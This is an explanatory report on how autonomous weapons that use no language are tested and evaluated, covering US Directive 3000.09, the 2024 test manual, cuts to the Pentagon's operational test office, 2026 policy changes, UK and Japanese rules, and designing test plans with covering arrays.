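# Testing and evaluation of autonomous weapons that do not use language

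## What is tested, and why question-and-answer evaluation does not work

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Some drones are autonomous weapons, as are some guns that defend ships against missiles. Testing and evaluation means finding out how such a weapon behaves, both before a military adopts it and while it is in service, so that engineers, commanders and lawyers can judge whether and where to use it. Not every autonomous weapon relies on artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and the person operating one may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, or where. Testing is very important because nobody approves each shot, so any confidence in it must come from earlier work.

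Most of these weapons use no language. They take in radar echoes, infrared images or radio signals and produce steering and firing commands. A tester cannot ask them questions, which rules out most of the methods that researchers have developed for chatbots and other language models.

### Definitions, and three weapons that differ

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Lundgren and Wood call it the "standard" view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars hold some version of it. The directive's first edition, in 2012, referred to "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly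 changed.

The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. The weapon may find, track and rank targets and time the shot by itself, provided that a person chooses what to attack.

Three real weapons show the range. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and others mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself, because a fast missile close to the ship leaves the crew only seconds to respond. Operators decide when to switch that mode on, watch the display and can order the gun to hold fire. The Phalanx therefore fits the US Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which operators can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

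The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It attacks radar transmitters. A crew chooses the area and launch time, but which radar the drone strikes depends on what is transmitting when it arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the US definition.

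Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, leave far more to the operator, who flies the drone for most of its route, selects the target and gives up control only for the final dive. During the dive, automatic guidance can keep the drone on that target even if the data link fails.

A weapon's class depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack, so the armed forces using them run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Similarly, the department counts a "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Testing such a missile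 without those procedures leaves out part of what makes it semi-autonomous. Likewise, trials of an Altius with an operator approving every attack give little evidence about the drone without that approval step.

Public information about which autonomous weapons are in use is poor. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had done the same in Libya, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, contains claims both that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already doing so.

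### Disputes that change what a tester counts

Some arguments over definitions directly affect scoring. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general type of tank does not qualify. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then look for single tanks nearby. If they may not, a hit on an enemy tank of the right model could still be a false engagement, meaning an attack on an unintended target, and the test team would need a record of which tanks had belonged to the original group.

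It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that an earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment the weapon could work without. The new wording may cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third attacks, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Such a network is hard to test on a range because its components are not fixed in advance. Lundgren and Wood object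 to the breadth of the characterisation for a different reason, which is that a system built to hit only equipment is still "capable of" killing, for example when debris falls on a town.

The CSIS paper, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes widening the US definition too, to cover command software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. The Pentagon has an opportunity to make this change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. At the UN, states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on an international instrument and left open whether it will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

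Narrower definitions have their own problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. Other writers make learning during operation part of the definition. Lundgren and Wood reject this, partly because a weapon that might alter its own program in use almost certainly could not go through the testing required before fielding. Their standard view has the opposite weakness, since it covers even landmines, which the US directive expressly excludes. The broad functional definition is still more useful for testing, because it identifies weapons by the absence of a person between activation and attack, which is what makes them difficult to test.

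### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target, from selection to effect. An example is a ship's gun in automatic mode firing at a missile flying low over the waves towards the ship.

The radar first senses by sending out pulses and receiving echoes. An enemy jammer on the same frequency can bury the missile's echo in noise. Software then detects possible objects by separating their echoes from the background. Its designers had to choose a threshold, and one high enough to exclude wave crests may also exclude a small missile just above them. The software classifies the object by comparing features such as speed and heading with stored criteria for a threat. A friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship might meet all of them. Meanwhile, the system tracks the object by joining successive measurements into a path and predicting the next position.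 When two objects cross, the software can attach new measurements to the wrong path and so apply one object's correct classification to the other.

In the step that engineers call the decision, the system applies rules to check whether the object is inside the permitted sector, close enough, and more urgent than the others. A coding error in the ranking can point the gun at a missile that is going to miss while another closes in. The gun then fires or aborts. An operator who has recognised a friendly aircraft may order it to hold fire, but the order may arrive a second too late. Finally, the radar assesses the result. If it misclassifies falling wreckage as a missile still in flight, the gun wastes ammunition on it.

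In the Switchblade 600, a person classifies and decides, and the automatic part mainly tracks and steers. The Harpy detects radar transmissions instead of sending out pulses, so an enemy crew can defeat its first step by switching the radar off. Many causes of failure lie outside the machine. The department's list includes human error, poor interaction between people and machine, decoys, and enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

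Small failure rates at each step add up along the chain. Suppose that each of the six steps from sensing to firing succeeds in 98 engagements out of 100, and that failures at different steps are independent. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89 times in 100. But real failures are connected. Heavy rain can weaken sensing, detection and classification together, so a gun with a good average success rate may work almost every time on a clear day and fail often in a storm. A test programme therefore needs separate results for each set of conditions, and it needs to test whole engagements as well as single parts.

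### Three properties and the basic vocabulary

Evaluators first assess reliability, which is whether the weapon consistently does what its designers intended in the conditions they built it for. They also assess discrimination, which is the weapon's ability to tell lawful, intended targets from civilians, friendly forces, decoys and background. Human control is whether people can set the weapon's limits, understand what it is doing and stop it in time.

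A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. A radar-hunting drone that struck every transmitter on a given frequency, including an airport's, would be reliable but would discriminate badly. Even if it discriminated well, its operators would have no control after launch if they couldn't call it back. A weapon could also avoid false engagements by never firing. The department rules this out by defining the reduction of failures as bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", so testers have to count missed targets as well as wrong ones.

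*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. Testing generates data about the system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the system, usually someone outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement together with military need, cost and schedule.

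The two main kinds of test are developmental and operational. Engineers run developmental tests while building the system, to find faults and check specifications. For the ship's gun, they might fly target drones past it at set heights and measure the distance at which the radar detects them. In operational tests, typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to learn whether it works for its mission. For the gun, this might mean an ordinary crew using it at sea with other ships and aircraft around. Both kinds of test contribute to verification, which checks that the gun matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what the ship needs. A gun that meets a requirement to stop missiles at a certain speed passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy's missiles fly faster.

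Every kind of trial also uses the terms "operating envelope" and "ground truth". The operating envelope is the stated range of places, weather, targets, interference and tasks for which the weapon is meant to work. Results from inside the envelope do not show how the weapon will behave outside it. Ground truth is an independent record of what was present and what happened. If the only evidence that a vehicle was a tank is the weapon's own classification, testers cannot tell whether it was wrong.

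### Why methods for language models do not carry over

People who evaluate language models commonly grade their answers to large sets of prompts. They also try to provoke bad behaviour through adversarial conversations, known as red-teaming, and read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Tests designed for one kind of AI may likewise not suit another.

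A prompt costs little to run and can be repeated exactly, so an evaluator can send the same thousand questions to two versions of a model and know that the inputs were identical. A weapon's input is a physical scene, which can't be reproduced exactly because the light changes, engines warm up and wind moves the branches. A scenario, which is a written plan for a scene, takes the place of the prompt. It might specify two tanks, one of them under camouflage netting, with a civilian lorry idling nearby, at dusk, in light rain, under jamming. Each live trial requires range time, crews and target vehicles. A loitering munition that attacks with a live warhead also destroys itself, so the result is evidence about the design and the production line rather than about a unit that could still be used in combat. These demands keep the number of trials small, so the choice of scenarios matters much more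 than the choice of any one prompt in a set of thousands.

Evaluators of a language model compare its text with an answer key or have a judge score it. A weapon's output is a path through the air and an explosion, so testers have to reconstruct what happened from position recorders on the vehicles, cameras and radars around the range, and synchronised clocks. Even a hit on the right vehicle can mislead them. If the seeker locked on to a hot generator parked beside the tank, testers will record a success, but the weapon may miss a tank that has no generator beside it.

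Conversational red-teaming also has a physical counterpart, in which an opposing team uses decoys, camouflage and jammers. Testers in both look for weaknesses as an intelligent enemy would, but physical red-teaming is much slower. Someone attacking a chatbot reads each reply and adjusts the next message within seconds, while a team facing a drone may see one pass, learn only that the drone turned away, and need a day to build a better decoy.

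A stated reason is the hardest part of question-and-answer evaluation to replace. Testers can ask a language model why it gave an answer, though its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. Testers cannot get even that from a weapon without language, so they rely on timestamped internal data: the sensor images, the objects detected, the scores for each class, the tracks and the rule that released the shot. This record can show that the software gave a lorry a score of 0.93 for "tank" and fired because the threshold was 0.90. The record alone does not show which features of the lorry produced the score. To find out, testers have to change the scene, by removing the load or turning the vehicle, and see when the score drops.

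All these methods work only if, as Richard and colleagues put it, testers can bound or divide the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though they need not list every behaviour in advance. A weapon with a fixed program and a stated operating envelope gives testers at least a starting point for doing this.

Agents built on frontier AI models, such as large language models, are entering military command software. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues argue that such agents need different tests, because an agent that chooses its own sources and keeps a memory between sessions may no longer be the system that testers examined a week earlier.

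## What the rules require testers to show

The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. It lists what the armed services must show about a weapon before they field it, and it names the officials who must approve the most autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

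### The testing clauses of Directive 3000.09

The first requirement is realism. The Department of Defense wants testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial of a radar-hunting drone would fall short if the radar stayed switched on in one place, because a real crew would turn it off, move it or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy. Because the countermeasures must be "realistic and practicable", testers need to try only those an enemy could really use, not all those an engineer could imagine. Somebody still has to judge what the enemy can do, and that judgement may be out of date by the time of the trial.

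A weapon must finish its attack within the time and geographic area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 edition mentioned only time, and the 2023 edition added area. If a commander limits a loitering munition to 30 minutes and a 10-by-10-kilometre square, testers would want to know whether it stays inside the square when a jammer blocks satellite navigation, and what it does if time runs out halfway through a dive. Termination needs separate trials, because tests in which the munition finds a target early don't show whether it can end an attack when it reaches a limit.

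The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise both "the probability and consequences of failures". Some designs reduce the consequences without making failures less likely. For example, a drone that disarms its warhead whenever it loses its target may lose targets as often as any other drone, but it does less harm when it does. Because an enemy might also cause a failure by breaking into the software, the services must repeat cyber tests during development.

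Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. For example, two drones that each steer away from the other might both leave their permitted area, though each works correctly when flown alone. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Speed matters because an enemy may repaint its vehicles in a week, and a classifier that takes a year to update would be wrong for most of that year.

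Finally, the services must retest weapons after changes to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive bases this retesting on the weapon's operating states, which for a ship's gun might include searching, tracking, firing and holding fire. A table called the state transition matrix shows which state can follow which. If an update adds a new state, testers have to examine how the gun behaves in it. If an update changes the table, for example by letting the gun go from searching to firing without tracking first, the whole system may need another operational test. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests.

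These requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, and they apply however the department buys a weapon. A service cannot avoid them by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any release for operational use as fielding. The directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of false engagements, but the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

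### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 text stated that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons behaved in these ways, which the 2023 text changed to "provide sufficient confidence". Officials presented the revision as small. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense, and the department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged.

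The new wording is still an improvement for testers, because no test programme could satisfy the old wording. Thirty flights without a false engagement do not ensure that the thirty-first will go well, especially if the weather or the enemy is different. A test team can, however, report how much confidence the trials support.

The weakness is the word "sufficient", which the directive does not define. The closest it comes is in the criteria for senior review, which require testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A weapon for use over empty ocean could thus pass on less evidence than one for use over a city. In practice, the officials who sign the approval decide how much less, and an official in a hurry can accept thin evidence without breaking the rule. The revision was also incomplete, since the first sentence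 of the directive's section on testing still includes the words "to ensure".

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass senior review twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve it each time. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sit on both reviews. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

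At the first review, reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a test plan exists. At the second, they have to verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor it in service. Lawyers review the weapon at both points. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

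Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

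Early versions of the Switchblade 600 fit the first group, and the Phalanx gun fits the second. A drone like the Harpy, which picks its own radar after launch, would probably need review if the US developed one. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the testing requirements, and programme staff must document why they think a weapon is exempt. This classification determines whether anyone outside the normal purchasing system looks at the evidence.

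In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its criteria. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the service still has to test. With a waiver, however, the senior review panel would not check whether the testing was good enough.

The U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law does not let Congress veto a waiver, and a weapon could be in combat for four weeks before the committees learn of the waiver. The requirement also applies to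 "any successor directive", so the department cannot avoid it by replacing the 2023 text.

### The 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebooks

Department of Defense staff must follow the department's directives, instructions and manuals, while its guidebooks are only advisory. The most detailed binding text on operational tests of AI and autonomy is Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

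The manual's most useful addition is to separate data into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model, which might be a classifier that recognises tanks, and a validation set to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a third set, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set to themselves, because a developer who knows what is in it can tune the model to pass, perhaps without meaning to. This independent set must share no items with the others and must mix familiar conditions with new ones. If all the training pictures show tanks in a desert, the fourth set might include tanks in snow, and the score on those pictures would be a better guide to how the weapon will perform in a future war.

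The manual also requires testers to work with the programme manager to get access to a system's training data and model written into the contract, because the company may treat them as trade secrets. Live-fire tests, which examine how a system damages targets and survives attack, must include attempts to corrupt its data and to deceive its model. Operational testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected.

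The manual is binding, but parts of it are optional. Testers "may" use the listed methods when they test an AI model by itself, but they "must" use the methods listed for testing the model inside the complete system. This priority is sensible because a classifier that scores well on stored pictures can still fail when its camera vibrates. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for the programmes the office oversees.

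A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature. A drone whose steering software was trained by reinforcement learning still has to meet Directive 3000.09, but the manual has no detailed procedures for testing it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, and its introduction states that it "is not a directive". A companion guidebook covers AI models. The autonomy guidebook advises test teams to join a programme while engineers are still writing its requirements, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable. To make "avoid civilians" measurable, for example, a requirement could limit how often the weapon may select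 a civilian lorry in stated weather and at a stated distance.

The same authors recommend assurance cases, adversarial testing, runtime monitors and recordings of the software's internal decisions. They also want developers' tests, developmental tests and operational tests to overlap and share data, instead of running one after another as in older programmes. Programmes don't have to follow this advice, but a separate instruction requires verification, validation and formal acceptance of any simulation used to support a department decision.

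### Who does the testing

The company that builds a weapon, which has the best access to the software and the strongest interest in a good result, tests it first. Government teams then run or supervise developmental tests. Each service also has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which tries the weapon with ordinary troops and is separate from the office buying it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is above these agencies, and the director's office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were good enough. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created the office because of concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that legislators were not getting the information they needed.

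On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff before the order (82 civilian and 12 military). Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), set a new level of 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* gives the new total as 46, apparently because it counts one senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. Either way, the office lost about half its staff, and all the losses were civilian. Hegseth also ended most of its contract support, which the magazine puts at 100 to 200 people. The director could ask for more money after 60 days.

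According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also said the cuts would save about $300 million a year. Warren replied that the decision "will cost service members’ lives and waste taxpayer dollars". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, questioned in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* how the office could still meet its legal duty to oversee operational tests of every major programme.

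Later evidence supports the critics on capacity. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the changes had reduced DOT&E's ability to oversee operational and live-fire testing for 173 weapon systems. The lost posts included action officers, who assess individual programmes, but the reorganisation also added a technical director and a team for space and strategic weapons. Funding has continued to fall too. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a 2025 USNI News report of an 80% budget cut, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

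DOT&E now has fewer than half as many civilian staff as before, which matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others. The 2024 manual asks operational testers to maintain secret test data, understand trained models and keep evaluating a weapon as it changes, and DOT&E has to judge whether they did all this properly.

### The changes of 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. He also told national security officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and asked for plans for an AI test range if money is available.

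The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for "rigorous" measures, including testing. Its definition of robustness could make testing harder. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the 2023 directive has testers check AI against its design requirements. If officials adopt the new definition in the directive, testers will have to try weapons outside their intended operating conditions as well as within them.

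The deadline has passed, but no new directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July. The department may have finished a text without releasing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Outsiders can therefore judge a test programme only against the 2023 text, the last public version.

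Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking what would reduce the risks if a revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He worried about attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also worried that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident on an ally's territory, hoping the ally would then expel US forces. This is a good test case for the clause on adaptive adversaries because the enemy wants the weapon to hit the wrong target rather than simply miss. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS about a week after sending the letter (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

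In the same month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would put much of the directive into law. According to Liang, it would write the senior review into statute, set criteria for testing, and require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. DOT&E would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, adding to the office's work just as the Pentagon proposed to cut its budget. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave the details to the department. Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

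Testing may also move to a new organisation. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the office that manages uncrewed systems will handle developmental testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee proposed a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set dates for nominating a commander and consulting Congress. The reported milestones do not mention testing.

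This arrangement has some benefit because people who train with drones every week know how troops will use them and can repeat a trial soon after a software update. The risk is that an organisation whose purpose is to field drones quickly would also judge whether they are ready. Congress set up DOT&E to counter that kind of conflict of interest, and the new command would need an outside check at least as strong as DOT&E.

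### The arguments for speed and for caution

The case for faster approval starts with foreign competition. In NSPM-11, Trump argues that bureaucracy held back American use of AI while competitors kept fielding their own systems. According to the revised targeting doctrine, the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is adopted. Slow approval also leads to deaths, because troops who wait for a weapon must fight without it. The department has used similar reasoning for defences against drones, and issued guidance meant to shorten their approval process (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

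People who want caution answer that an untested weapon may not be an advantage. Gallego's letter and Warren's objections both rest on the harm that US troops or civilians may suffer if a fault is found only in combat. Horowitz takes a position between the two sides. He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to pass a law protecting human judgement over the use of force.

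Whether a reform sacrifices evidence about the weapon depends on which delay it removes. Waiting for a signature produces no evidence, and neither does repeating a test that the developer has already run well. The overlapping tests in the 2025 guidebook could save that time with little loss of evidence. Flying fewer trials or cutting independent review of the results also saves time, but testers learn less about the weapon. The public evidence suggests that the 2025 staff cuts mostly had this effect, since GAO found that they weakened oversight. The new directive could either remove unproductive delays or reduce what testers learn.

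### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK's closest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a binding directive that covers AI throughout defence, in offices as well as in weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must consider testing throughout a system's life. The directive applies only to systems that use AI, whereas the US directive applies to weapons according to what they do. A gun that uses fixed rules to select which incoming missiles to shoot down falls under the US directive, but could fall outside the British one if those rules do not count as AI.

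Japan's Ministry of Defense issued guidelines in June 2025 for the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, and high-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Unlike the Pentagon, the ministry rules out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons.

All three countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 statement. Its signatories agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested within those uses throughout its life. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, 58 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia, China, Iran and India have not.

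## Choosing test conditions and the number of trials

Directive 3000.09 leaves the test team to choose the conditions and the number of trials. The team has to base both choices on the weapon's operating envelope and on the flights, targets and range days it can afford. The conditions determine which faults the trials can reveal, and the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the team can claim.

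### From an operating envelope to a test plan

A loitering munition might look for tanks with a camera and an infrared seeker. Its operating envelope might cover day and night, distances up to three kilometres, open country and villages, several models of tank, and an enemy who jams satellite navigation and sets out decoys. Planners first turn this description into factors, which are conditions that might change the result: light, distance, clutter, target type and interference. They then choose levels for each factor, which are the values they will test. The levels for light might be day, dusk and night.

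The list of test conditions for a real weapon is much longer. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook names ten factors for weather alone, including sun angle and visibility, and also lists terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces. It estimates that there could easily be billions or trillions of possible combinations. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that small changes in input can alter an AI model's output, so planners cannot safely assume that a weapon will behave the same way in two conditions that look alike to a person.

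Even four factors at three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. If planners keep to one model of tank, nine runs are enough to cover every pair of levels:

| Run | Light | Distance | Clutter | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | 1 km | Open ground | None |
| 2 | Day | 2 km | Trees | Jamming |
| 3 | Day | 3 km | Village | Decoys |
| 4 | Dusk | 1 km | Trees | Decoys |
| 5 | Dusk | 2 km | Village | None |
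| 6 | Dusk | 3 km | Open ground | Jamming |
| 7 | Night | 1 km | Village | Jamming |
| 8 | Night | 2 km | Open ground | Decoys |
| 9 | Night | 3 km | Trees | None |

Every pair of levels from different columns appears together in exactly one run. Run 7 combines night and village, for example, and run 4 combines trees and decoys. No plan with fewer than nine runs can cover every pair, because any two factors have nine combinations of levels. Adding target type as a fifth factor with three levels would triple the total number of combinations to 243, but planners could still cover every pair with 11 runs.

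### Designed experiments and combinatorial coverage

Statisticians use tables like this one in designed experiments, which measure how much each factor changes the result. The team might record the distance at which the seeker first recognises the tank, then compare the average for the three day runs with the average for the three night runs. Each group contains every distance, every kind of clutter and every kind of interference once, so the other factors balance out. Planners also put the runs in random order where they can. Otherwise, the effect of a camera slowly drifting out of focus could be mistaken for an effect of light. The order can't be fully random because the team can't switch between day and night after each flight.

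The comparison works only if the effect of each factor does not depend on the others. Suppose the seeker works well in villages at other times and at night in other places, but badly in villages at night, when warm walls resemble engines. Only run 7 combines these two conditions, and its poor result lowers the averages for night, villages, one kilometre and jamming, so the team could blame any of them. Nine results are just enough to estimate an overall average and the separate effects of four factors, but not to detect such an interaction or measure chance variation. A team that suspects an interaction needs more runs and has to repeat some of them.

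Software testers use the same kind of table, which they call a covering array, to find faults. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set of tests. The nine runs cover all 54 pairs but only 36 of the 108 combinations of three levels. They would miss a fault that appears only when night, village and decoys coincide. Covering every combination of three takes 27 runs, and every combination of four takes all 81.

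The reason to test only pairs or triples of factors is that most known faults in ordinary software depend on only a few factors. This is less certain for a learned classifier, whose inputs are the many thousands of pixels in each image. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) considers covering arrays well suited to testing neural networks that detect objects, but warns that a fault may depend on more factors than the array combines. Testers therefore usually add randomly chosen runs.

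Testers can also measure coverage in the developer's training pictures before any flight. If no picture shows a tank in a village at dusk, they know to include that combination in the independent test set that the 2024 manual requires.

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) points out that a covering array can reveal a fault without identifying its cause. If only run 7 fails, any of the six pairs of conditions in it could be responsible. Testers can narrow this down with four more runs, each changing only one of run 7's four conditions. If the munition still fails without jamming or from a different distance, but succeeds by day or on open ground, the cause is probably the combination of night and a village.

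Testing a factor only at chosen levels can also miss faults. Distance varies continuously, so a plan with runs at one, two and three kilometres will miss a fault that occurs only around 1.4 kilometres. A plan also leaves out any factor that the planners did not think of. According to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the effectiveness of combinatorial testing depends on how well testers choose the factors and values. If rain on a tank's armour changes its infrared image and nobody listed wet armour as a factor, tests that cover every listed factor can still miss the faults that wet armour causes.

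Bad weather or a crash may also end a trial campaign early, so testers can do the most valuable runs first. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes this practice as common when testers can carry out only part of a test suite.

### Searching for the boundary where behaviour changes

A fixed test plan uses as many runs in conditions where the munition plainly works as in conditions where its behaviour changes. In an adaptive search, software uses the result of each run to choose the next scenario. This can take hundreds or thousands of runs, so engineers do it in simulation, and the findings depend on how accurate the simulator is.

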